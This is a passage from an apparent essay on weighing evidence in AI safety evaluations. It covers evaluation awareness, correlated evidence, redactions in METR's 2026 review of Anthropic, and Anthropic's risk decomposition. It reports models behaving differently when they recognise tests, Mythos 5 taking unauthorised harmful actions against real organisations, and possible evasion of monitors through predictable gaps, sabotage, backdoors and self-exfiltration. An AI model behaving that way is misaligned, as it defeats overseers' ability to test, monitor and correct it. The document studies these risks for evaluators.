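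Adding prompts helps only slowly, and it is more efficient to find tests on which dangerous and harmless models behave very differently. In Kaur's illustrative example, a campaign by people who adapt their attempts as they go would draw harmful behaviour from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is one ninth, which provides as much evidence as a clean result on about 4,400 of the prompts described above. A campaign that succeeded 90% of the time against both models would not help tell them apart.

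Evaluation awareness makes tests worse at distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones. In the example at the start of this section, a dangerous model failed 30% of the time. If it recognised half of all tests and behaved well in those, it would fail only 15% of the time. The ratio for a pass would move from 0.72 to 0.88, so a pass would provide less than half as much reassurance. The ratio for a failure would drop from 10 to 5, which is still substantial. Adding more tests may not fix this, because the model could pass many of them simply by recognising them as tests.

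It is unclear how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped some substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. An evaluator who knows only the 43% figure can tell that the audit deserves less weight, but not how much less.

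A model's awareness that it is being tested can also weaken the evidence from a failed test. When Anthropic recreated the hacking incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly said that the setting was simulated. A harmless model that knew nobody could get hurt might do the same. The automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. The gap between 82% and about 30% is better evidence, because all three models faced much the same artificial conditions. However, Anthropic is wary of using these tests to rank its models precisely.

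### Interviews

People tend to feel they have learned a lot from a conversation. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson asked students to predict two fellow students' grades for that term. They gave the predictors good background information, including earlier grades, and let them interview one of the two however they liked. The interviews made the predictions worse. In one version of the experiment, the interviewees secretly used a random rule to choose their answers, and the interviewers were just as confident in their impressions. In a later study, people said they would rather have a random interview than none.

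Irrelevant detail can dilute good evidence. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley found that people made less extreme predictions about a person when they were given irrelevant facts along with relevant ones. An irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the judgement. But people often seem to average likelihood ratios when they should multiply them. If one finding has a ratio of 10 and two others have a ratio of 1, multiplying gives 10, while taking the geometric mean gives about 2.2. An evaluator who learns that a monitor was off for a week, and then spends an hour hearing how much the staff care about safety, could easily leave less worried than the first fact warrants.

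The experiments by Dana and colleagues are a good reason to distrust the general impression an interview leaves. They don't show that staff interviews are useless, because the students in them were trying to predict how a person would perform, whereas evaluators mostly interview staff to find out facts about the company.

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same questions, fixed in advance, and scores each answer against a written standard before forming an overall view. There is good evidence from hiring that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and colleagues (2022) estimated a correlation with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Hiring differs from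 safety evaluation, but much of the benefit probably comes from asking about the same specific things each time, and safety evaluators can do that too.

How much an answer should move a judgement depends largely on how the question is worded. If an evaluator asks an engineer whether the monitoring is good, perhaps 90% will say yes when it is and 80% when it isn't, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The evaluator could instead ask when the monitor last missed something, who noticed and where the record is. If 70% of engineers with a working system could give an answer that checks out, and only 10% of those without one could, such an answer has a likelihood ratio of 7. These percentages are guesses, but the second question is clearly better because it is hard to answer well unless the monitoring works.

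Specific questions can also work in writing, and they can bring out facts that rarely come up unless somebody asks. For its March 2026 review, METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about particular parts of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. One concerned Anthropic's scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power. The answers led METR to downgrade a significant objection to a minor one. They also revealed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and that Anthropic had then put those through a basic human check.

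In another answer, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments. Both changes were reasonable, because problems in one set of experiments are also evidence about how carefully the company checked the rest.

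### Control descriptions

Financial auditors, who have long had to judge safeguards that companies describe in writing, distinguish a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would work when run as described, and it operates effectively if people actually run it that way. In *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, requires auditors to test both. It ranks the ways of testing operation from weakest to strongest: asking staff (which is not enough on its own), watching them, inspecting records, and independently performing the control again.

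A description of a safeguard is evidence of how it was designed, but very weak evidence that it is running, because a company that sincerely believes it is running will write the same description either way. The plan to isolate Anthropic's hacking tests from the internet was good, for example, but the isolation wasn't in place. Anthropic traced the failure to a misunderstanding with its partner, and said that carefully checking every possible connection beforehand would have helped to reveal it. Spending a minute trying to load an outside web page from one of the test machines would have been more informative than reading any document.

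The same caution applies to reviews that rely on descriptions. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had only Anthropic's report, called their October review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the safeguards sounded adequate but not check whether they worked.

Even a safeguard that is running may not catch what it should. After the incidents, Anthropic tested several of its safeguards on the transcripts of the first three. The classifiers on its released models would have blocked all three, and a separate check on actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that looks for sabotage after the fact would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned Anthropic most. Some newer monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had built them to catch this kind of failure, so their success is weaker evidence about other kinds.

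Evaluators can measure how well a safeguard operates by planting harmless imitations of bad behaviour, without warning the people who run it, and counting how many it catches. As with transcripts, if the safeguard catches all of 50 independent imitations, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/50, or 6%. Whether 6% is acceptable depends on whether catching a model once is enough to stop it. The result covers only the systems and period the evaluators tested. For example, evaluators would have learned nothing from 50 successes on Anthropic's public products about the contractor chats where its biological-weapons classifiers were not running.

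## Evidence that overlaps or has been selected

Once an evaluator has a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, the obvious next step is to multiply them all together. This is correct only if the pieces are conditionally independent. Two observations A and B are conditionally independent given a hypothesis H if someone who already knew that H was true would learn nothing about B from seeing A:

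P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H)

The same must hold if H is false. Two test results can be strongly correlated across models and still meet this condition if they agree only because sound models pass and misaligned ones fail. The condition fails when something else, such as evaluation awareness, makes a misaligned model pass both.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has serious hidden misalignment. The model then passes three tests. A sound model always passes each test and a misaligned one passes each 20% of the time, so each pass is five times as likely if the model is sound. If the evaluator treats the tests as independent, the odds of misalignment fall from 1 to 9 to 1/9 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 to 1,125, which is a probability of about 0.09%.

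Now suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of recognising all three tests and passing them for that reason. If it doesn't recognise them, it passes each with a probability of one in nine, which keeps its overall pass rate on each test at 20%. Its chance of passing all three is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

and not the 0.008 that independence would imply. The evaluator is left with a 1.1% chance of misalignment, about twelve times as much as before, although each test taken alone is exactly as good as it was.

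The first pass lowers the probability from 10% to 2.2%, the second to 1.2% and the third to 1.1%. More tests of the same kind would lower it by almost nothing, because a model that recognises them all will pass them all. A fourth piece of evidence would bring it down to about 0.2% if it was also five times more likely for a sound model but didn't depend on whether the model recognised tests. So the evaluator should multiply by each new piece's ratio *given the evidence already counted*, which is only 1.1 for the third test here.

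Evidence is especially unlikely to be independent when the hypothesis is broad. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, point out that two pieces of evidence can be independent given a system's exact failure rate but dependent given only that the rate is above 1 in 1,000. "Misaligned" is also a broad hypothesis, covering crude models that fail most tests and careful ones that pass most of them. If a misaligned model passes one test, it is more likely to be a careful one, and therefore more likely to pass the next.

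### Drawing the shared causes

A Bayesian network is a diagram that keeps track of these shared causes. Each uncertain thing is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to whatever it directly influences. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The missing arrows matter as much as the ones on the page, since each is an assumption of conditional independence. Volcanologists have built such a network for the 1976 crisis on Guadeloupe. A simple one for an AI company might look like this:

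| Node | Arrows come from |
|---|---|
| The model is misaligned | none |
| The model recognises tests | none |
| The monitoring works | none |
| Results of tests 1, 2 and 3 | misaligned; recognises tests |
| The monitoring finds nothing | misaligned; monitoring works |
| An internal dashboard shows the monitoring as working | monitoring works |
| An engineer says in an interview that it works | dashboard |
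| The control description says that it works | dashboard |

Evaluators could easily miss the kind of overlap in the last two rows. Suppose the dashboard shows the monitor as working 95% of the time when it works and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the engineer and whoever wrote the control description both only repeat what the dashboard shows, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 95/30, or about 3.2. An evaluator who counted them as two independent sources would square this ratio and get about 10. If the evaluator initially gave the monitoring an 80% chance of working, the chance that it doesn't work would fall to 7% with the correct ratio and 2.4% with the mistaken one.

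Something like this could have happened with the hacking tests that Anthropic and its partner wrongly believed they had cut off from the internet. An evaluator who read the plan and asked people at both organisations would presumably have got three consistent accounts, all containing the same mistake.

A network also helps an evaluator decide what to investigate next. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a method for developers to prioritise the possible flaws in a safety argument. In the example of the three tests, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 10% chance that a misaligned model recognises them. Evidence that halved this chance would cut the risk from 1.1% to about 0.6%, which no number of extra tests could do.

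However, someone has to fill in the tables. Littlewood and Wright's network had only six nodes, but they still needed 12 separate numbers to analyse the simplest case. They were surprised by how hard it was to understand, and warned against trusting such a network's output when an analyst has only typed in figures and read off an answer.

### Arguments with two legs

Littlewood and Wright asked how much more confident engineers should be in a claim when two different arguments, or "legs", support it. In their example, the claim is that a piece of safety software fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the times it is needed. In the first leg, engineers run the software 4,602 times and see no failures. In the second, they prove that the program matches its written specification.

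The testing leg relies on an "oracle", meaning whatever decides whether an output was right, and a bad oracle could miss failures. The proof leg is of little use if the specification is wrong. These two problems are likely to occur together, since people who have misunderstood what the software should do may well write a bad specification and also misjudge the software's outputs.

In one example, the proof and the tests each leave a 12% doubt about the claim when used alone. Together they leave 4.5%, which is a real improvement but well above the 1.4% that comes from multiplying the two doubts. With different plausible beliefs, the proof leaves 12%, the tests 7.4% and the two together 6.2%, so the proof adds very little to the tests.

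Two legs of evidence can leave far more doubt when they tend to fail together. In another calculation, Littlewood and Wright assume that the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong and that the proof is infallible when the specification is right. The two legs then leave a doubt of 0.022% if the oracle is sound whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if the oracle is also wrong in all those cases. An AI company could create the same problem by using one model both to grade its alignment tests and to review suspicious transcripts, because a blind spot in that model would weaken both legs.

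More surprisingly, adding a supportive leg can lower confidence. In one of their examples, an expert starts 80% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. Together they raise it to only 96.7%, so an expert who has already seen the tests becomes less confident on learning that the proof succeeded.

This happens because the expert thinks that only about 1% of programs written to a correct specification are flawless, and that a flawed program will almost never pass a proof against a correct specification. In the model, any program passes a proof against a wrong specification, so a successful proof makes it more likely that the specification is wrong. After the proof, the expert's probability that the specification and the oracle are both wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%, and in that case the thousands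 of clean tests are worthless.

Good test results can also lower confidence by themselves. In another example, an expert's confidence falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. The results look too good, so the expert's probability that the oracle is broken rises from 0.6% to 47%.

In an AI version, suppose that sound models slip on 1 in 200 questions about honesty, and that a misaligned model which recognises the questions as a test never slips. If there is a 10% chance of misalignment, and a misaligned model has a 10% chance of recognising the test, a perfect score on 1,000 questions *raises* the probability of misalignment to more than 60%, because a sound model would get a perfect score less than 1% of the time. But if sound models recognise the test just as often, and are also more careful when they do, the probability stays at about 10%. To interpret a perfect score,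 evaluators would therefore need to know how sound models behave when they notice a test.

Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold beliefs like these. They admit that some of the numbers look unrealistic, such as near-certainty that the specification is right, and that their deliberately pessimistic assumptions may be partly responsible. They also prove that clean tests can't lower confidence in a claim that the software *never* fails, because perfect software is certain to pass. Likewise, sound models always pass in the example of the three tests, so a pass could never count against the model.

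I think the most useful lesson for evaluators is that they can't calculate a probability from each leg separately and then combine the two by a standard rule. They have to model whatever connects the legs, which takes extra work.

### Counting the same thing twice

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people don't make these corrections without a network. They asked people to estimate a hidden number using the independent estimates of four computers. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, which averaged that estimate with each of the other three in turn. The second group could work out all four estimates from these, so both groups had access to the same information.

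Suppose the computers' estimates are 12, 4, 4 and 4, so the best answer is 6. The second group, whose reports overlap, sees 12, 8, 8 and 8. Someone who just averages these counts the 12 several times and gets 9. Enke and Zimmermann scored the correct answer as 0 and complete neglect of the overlap as 1. The median score was 0.68 in the second group, equivalent to an answer of about 8 here, and 0.05 in the first. Each group had 47 people. With overlapping reports, higher pay only reduced the median to 0.65, but in a simpler version of the task it was 0.

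According to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, most participants could do the necessary arithmetic, but many approached the problem in the wrong way. Directing their attention to the correlation and the independent estimates behind it had large effects. Evaluators may get a similar benefit from writing down where each claim came from before deciding how much weight to give it. However, the participants were estimating a number in a laboratory, and professional evaluators might do better or worse with documents whose origins are much harder to trace.

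If 15 interviewed employees each estimate the same quantity and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of their estimates is only about as accurate as the average of three independent ones. The errors of colleagues who read the same internal messages could easily be that correlated. Interviewing 15 more people from the same team would help much less than finding one person with a different source of information.

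### When the company chooses the evidence

Suppose a company publishes five tests that its model passed. A sound model would pass every such test, and a dangerous one would have an independent 50% chance of passing each. If an outsider picked the five tests, the likelihood ratio in favour of soundness is 2⁵, or 32. But if the company ran 20 tests and picked five passes to publish, the ratio is almost exactly 1, because a dangerous model would also pass at least five tests 99.4% of the time. Since the published results are the same in both cases, an evaluator needs to know how many tests the company ran and who chose the ones in the report.

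*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) found, in a series of experiments on selected information, that some people corrected fully for the information they had not seen, while many did not correct for it at all.

A more suspicious reader might treat silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued for this in 1981. In a simple version of their argument, every company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and can publish it or stay silent. If readers assume that silent companies are average, every company with a score above 50 will publish. Readers then realise that the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the very worst companies stay silent, and readers can safely assume the worst about them.

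The argument depends on strong assumptions. Readers must know that the score exists. If half of companies never ran the test, and nobody can tell which, silence lowers a reader's estimate only from 50 to about 41. Publishing must also do the company no harm in itself. If it harms a company as much as a 20-point drop in readers' estimate would, companies scoring below 40 stay silent. Their average score is 20, so silence suggests a bad score but not the worst possible one. Readers must be able to check what a company publishes. They must also know what the company wants them to believe, or they can't tell which news it would rather hide.

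Treating silence as bad news can also discourage companies from looking for risks. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules might lead developers to avoid discovering them. Companies can also refuse outside testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. The refusal is some evidence of bad news, because a company that expected a good result would have had more reason to agree. This evidence is probably weak, because Anthropic couldn't have known the result and might have had other reasons to refuse.

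### The redactions of November 2026

METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a hard case for interpreting missing evidence. This matters for loss of control because faster research leaves less time to check each model before a more capable one replaces it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

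METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on this index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An outsider with only these figures could reasonably settle on a number well below 2. METR had also seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which included most of what METR found most informative.

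The redaction of evidence is only a weak reason to think that it is worse than what was published. Readers know the redacted evidence exists, because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But if the material could help competitors, as Anthropic says, the company had a reason to withhold it even if it was favourable. It is also unclear which way Anthropic would want to mislead people, if it wanted to. A company might want regulators to think its research is speeding up slowly and investors to think it is speeding up quickly.

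The redactions might still be evidence of a large speed-up, because information about a large speed-up is worth more to competitors than information about a small one, so a company has more reason to withhold it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the case for acceleration is stronger than the one it could publish, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

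That may well be right, but METR's estimate of "about twice" already takes the hidden evidence into account. A reader who accepts the estimate and then raises it because of the redactions counts that evidence twice. A reader who treats the index's 1.9 as independent confirmation of METR's 2 counts the index twice, because METR used it to reach its estimate.

Small omissions can matter, as the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and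 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was consistent with the estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure Anthropic was. It also left out Anthropic's view that any error was more likely to be an overestimate, which would have made the speed-up look smaller.

The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues provides a clearer case of selection. The examples withheld from Anthropic's report made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published ones did. Anthropic made no redactions to the review itself, so readers who checked only for redactions there would have missed the selection in the company's report.

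A report can have no redactions and still leave out details of the evidence it relies on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, mentions no specific redactions. But the February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave the details out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives readers more useful information by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions.

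### Publishing evidence or only judgements

Six weeks before the November assessment, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra thinks this matters more than trying to verify companies' vague safety claims.

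One argument for publication is that companies need to learn from each other. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough for them to copy the work. Publication also lets outside scientists contribute, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving fast. Finally, it lets people judge the evaluators, because it is hard to tell from a verdict alone whether an investigation was careful or just friendly to the company.

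Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and that companies will need some redactions. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which Cotra offers as a good example, described its methods but left out the prompts and code. The November assessment fell much further short of the ideal.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), writing on 4 December as Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

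The argument for redaction is partly commercial and partly about safety. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could cause the acceleration that worries METR. But only Anthropic and METR can tell how much of the redacted material does explain this.

In a reply the same day, Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping material from the public, but not from a parliamentary committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. This seems a good answer to the objection as White stated it. But sharing the material only with the committee would not provide most of what Cotra wants, because other companies and outside scientists still could not see it. The committee might also struggle to interpret evidence that researchers at METR and Anthropic found ambiguous, so it would probably need technical advisers with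 the same access.

Security is another reason to keep some evidence private, since a detailed list of what a company's monitors miss would help people, and perhaps models, evade them. Evaluators also depend on companies trusting them with secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer of their colleagues can check the reasoning.

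These objections apply much more strongly to publishing technical details than to describing what is missing. METR's table of withheld evidence gave readers some idea of what they couldn't see. An evaluator could also state what its estimate would have been from the public evidence alone. If METR had written that its estimate was 1.5 from the public evidence and 2 from all the evidence, readers would have known that the redacted material raised the estimate, and roughly by how much. Even that might reveal something Anthropic wanted to keep secret, but far less than the evidence itself would.

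## Splitting the risk into parts and multiplying

Almost all the evidence described so far bears on smaller questions, such as whether a model misbehaves when it gets the chance and whether a monitor would notice, and only indirectly on whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe. Analysts therefore split the risk into steps, estimate each one and combine the estimates. Nuclear engineers have long done this with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could together cause it.

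Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modeling into laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. They object that most published estimates of AI risk measure only what models can do. A high score on a hacking test, for example, doesn't show who would use the model, against what target, or how much damage would follow.

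Splitting a risk into parts also helps people locate their disagreements. If one evaluator puts a risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%, they may find that they disagree only about how well the monitoring works, which they can test.

The probability that several steps all happen is a product in which each step takes the earlier ones as given:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives the correct total when each probability is conditional on the parts before it, but it is easy to leave out those conditions. Suppose an analyst wants the chance that a model is misaligned and evades the monitor. The chance that it is misaligned should be multiplied by the chance that a *misaligned* model evades the monitor, which could be much higher than the chance for an ordinary one. Touzet and colleagues note that published work on quantifying AI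 risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

### Anthropic's August 2026 argument

Anthropic used this kind of decomposition for the misalignment part of its August risk report. It started with the total expected harm that safeguards fail to prevent, then set aside misalignment that someone deliberately engineers and harm by routes the report doesn't list, arguing that both are small.

The remaining risk is misalignment that emerges naturally and does harm by one of eight pathways. A model could undermine safety research by quietly putting less effort into all of it or by sabotaging particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

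Anthropic sorts the misalignment behind these pathways into three kinds. *Known* misalignment is a kind that the company has reason to think its models have. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it. *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the risk is

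probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

and the three products add up to the total. Anthropic rates the factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (already observed) | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
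| Unknown context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (claim 4) | Low, combined with probability (claim 4) | Low (claim 5) |

Anthropic accepts that known misalignment is common but thinks its models are mostly trying too hard to finish their tasks. When it published this view, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the British institute's hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real organisations.

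Anthropic has four arguments against unknown pervasive misalignment, based on earlier models, models it deliberately trained to misbehave, the training of the current models, and its alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic combines them into "very unlikely". That is reasonable only to the extent that the arguments could fail independently of one another.

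Anthropic acknowledges that the case against context-dependent misalignment is weaker. It relies mostly on experience and on the judgement that current models couldn't carry out every step of a catastrophe. Limited capability was also the main reason Jurkovic and colleagues gave for agreeing that the risk was low. thezvi objects that the relevant context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Misalignment of that kind could be widespread in real use without appearing in any test.

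The share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent is easy to misjudge, because monitors count incidents rather than harm. Suppose safeguards stop 90 incidents that would each have done one unit of harm, and miss 10 that each do 100 units. They have stopped 90% of the incidents but prevented only about 8% of the harm. The models that can do the most harm may also be the best at avoiding monitors, so the share of incidents stopped could easily overstate the share of harm prevented.

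### A premise that most of the factors share

Anthropic's first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate them and limit what they do. Most of the ratings in the table depend on this claim, although the table doesn't include it. The evidence for it is that models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively.

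If this claim is false, it is much less reassuring that Anthropic has seen no covert misalignment. Earlier models could have been misaligned without anyone noticing, and current ones could have passed their alignment tests dishonestly. The arguments about context-dependent misalignment would also weaken, because they largely repeat those about pervasive misalignment. The argument about deliberate engineering also assumes that a planted backdoor would be hard to hide. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that if this claim fails, many of its other claims would too.

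Arguments for safeguards also rely on multiplying probabilities. Anthropic argues that a harmful model would probably have to try many times, that many attempts would happen where monitors run, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, and a monitor reads a quarter of them at random and recognises half of those it reads. The chance that the monitor catches none is (1 − 0.125)²⁰, or about 7%. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a quarter of potentially impactful actions in common coding tools, but the other figures are illustrative.

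But a capable model might not choose its moments at random. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring misses some activity in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and a model that confined all 20 attempts to these gaps would escape detection every time. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these gaps. That is mildly reassuring, though a model with strong covert capabilities could have kept quiet about them.

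A simple example shows how much a shared premise can matter. Suppose the probability, the harm (as a fraction of the worst case) and the share not prevented are each 0.1. Their product is 0.001. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, and that each factor would then be 0.5. The answer becomes

0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.5³ = 0.00095 + 0.00625 ≈ 0.007

This is seven times the original figure, and 87% of it comes from the 5% chance that the premise is false.

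Adjusting each factor separately still gives too low an answer. The analyst would raise each factor to its average value, 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12, and multiply to get about 0.0017. That is only about a quarter of the correct answer, because the analyst has treated one doubt as three independent ones. The correct method is to multiply the factors once assuming the premise is true and once assuming it is false, then average the two products, weighting each by the probability of its case.

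The calculation also shows where more evidence would help. If better monitoring halved one factor in the case where the premise is true, the total risk would fall by about 7%, whereas evidence that halved the doubt about the premise would cut it by 43%.

The 5% is invented, and the real doubt could be larger. In 2025 METR questioned whether an earlier Claude model would reveal misaligned goals in its written reasoning. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 reviewed the August report with access to Anthropic's internal documents, and found that some evaluations had leaked into training data and that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. This weakens the evidence about covert capabilities, because a model that has trained on a test may recognise it more easily. Mythos 5 was reviewing an assessment of itself and took only 24 minutes, but Anthropic called its criticisms fair. If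 the doubt were 20%, the answer would be about 0.026.

Anthropic didn't multiply any numbers, so it didn't literally make this mistake. The first limitation it listed for its argument was that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. It also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty, which made a rough allowance for such problems, but nobody can tell from those words whether the allowance was close to sevenfold.

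### Branches missing from the tree

A decomposition can also leave out whole routes to disaster, and people tend not to notice. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated how many failures in 100 belonged to each branch, and on average put 7.8 under "all other problems".

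Other people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39 failures in 100. They should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14. When the researchers instead removed the branches for battery, fuel and other engine problems, people put 23 under "all other problems" when they should have put about 61. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing, raising "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

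People also thought a cause was more important when the researchers split its branch of the tree into two. Anthropic's list has two pathways for undermining safety research and one for undermining governments, which could make research sabotage seem a larger share of the risk than it is. Evaluators could check for this by merging or splitting the pathways and seeing whether their estimates change.

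Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the missing branches: the missing causes don't come to mind, it is unclear what "all other problems" covers, or people trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. This trust can be reasonable, since a company that has studied its models for years should know many of the likely routes to loss of control. But an evaluator who relies on it needs some evidence that the company's past lists were complete.

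Anthropic's record here is mixed. According to The Next Web, its February report left out the company's human feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the biological-weapons classifiers were off on those platforms. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. The omission concerned weapons rather than misalignment, but Anthropic produced both analyses.

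thezvi has a further objection to treating the eight pathways as representative. Anthropic chose them in advance and worked out how to deal with each, so success against them is poor evidence about a pathway nobody expected. It would be better evidence if the eight were a held-out test set, meaning cases the company had not used in designing its safeguards.

As a company gets better at dealing with the pathways it has listed, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from those it hasn't thought of. Suppose the total risk without safeguards is 1%, with 0.8 percentage points from listed pathways and 0.2 from unlisted ones. If safeguards prevent 95% of the risk from the listed pathways, 0.04 points of it remain. If they do nothing about the unlisted ones, the total is 0.24%, and five sixths of that comes from unlisted pathways.

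Anthropic replies with its seventh claim, that its threat modelling is sufficient. It says it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could find. For each pathway, it argues either that the harm is unlikely or that it would detect or limit the harm in time. General safeguards also help against pathways not on the list. If monitoring and access limits prevented half the unlisted risk in the example above, the total would fall to 0.14%.

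This reply weakens the objection but doesn't answer it. A better test would be to ask several outsiders to list their own pathways before seeing Anthropic's, then count how many of theirs Anthropic left out. If they found nothing important that Anthropic had missed, the claim would be much more convincing.

### When the argument itself is wrong

False premises and missing branches are only two of the ways an argument can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in the first version of *Probing the Improbable*, used their formula for flawed arguments to make a more general case against taking tiny risk estimates at face value. The case needs two premises: that the chance of a hidden flaw may be far greater than the calculated probability, and that disaster would usually be more likely than calculated if there were a flaw. However small the estimate, the probability of disaster is therefore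 at least

P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

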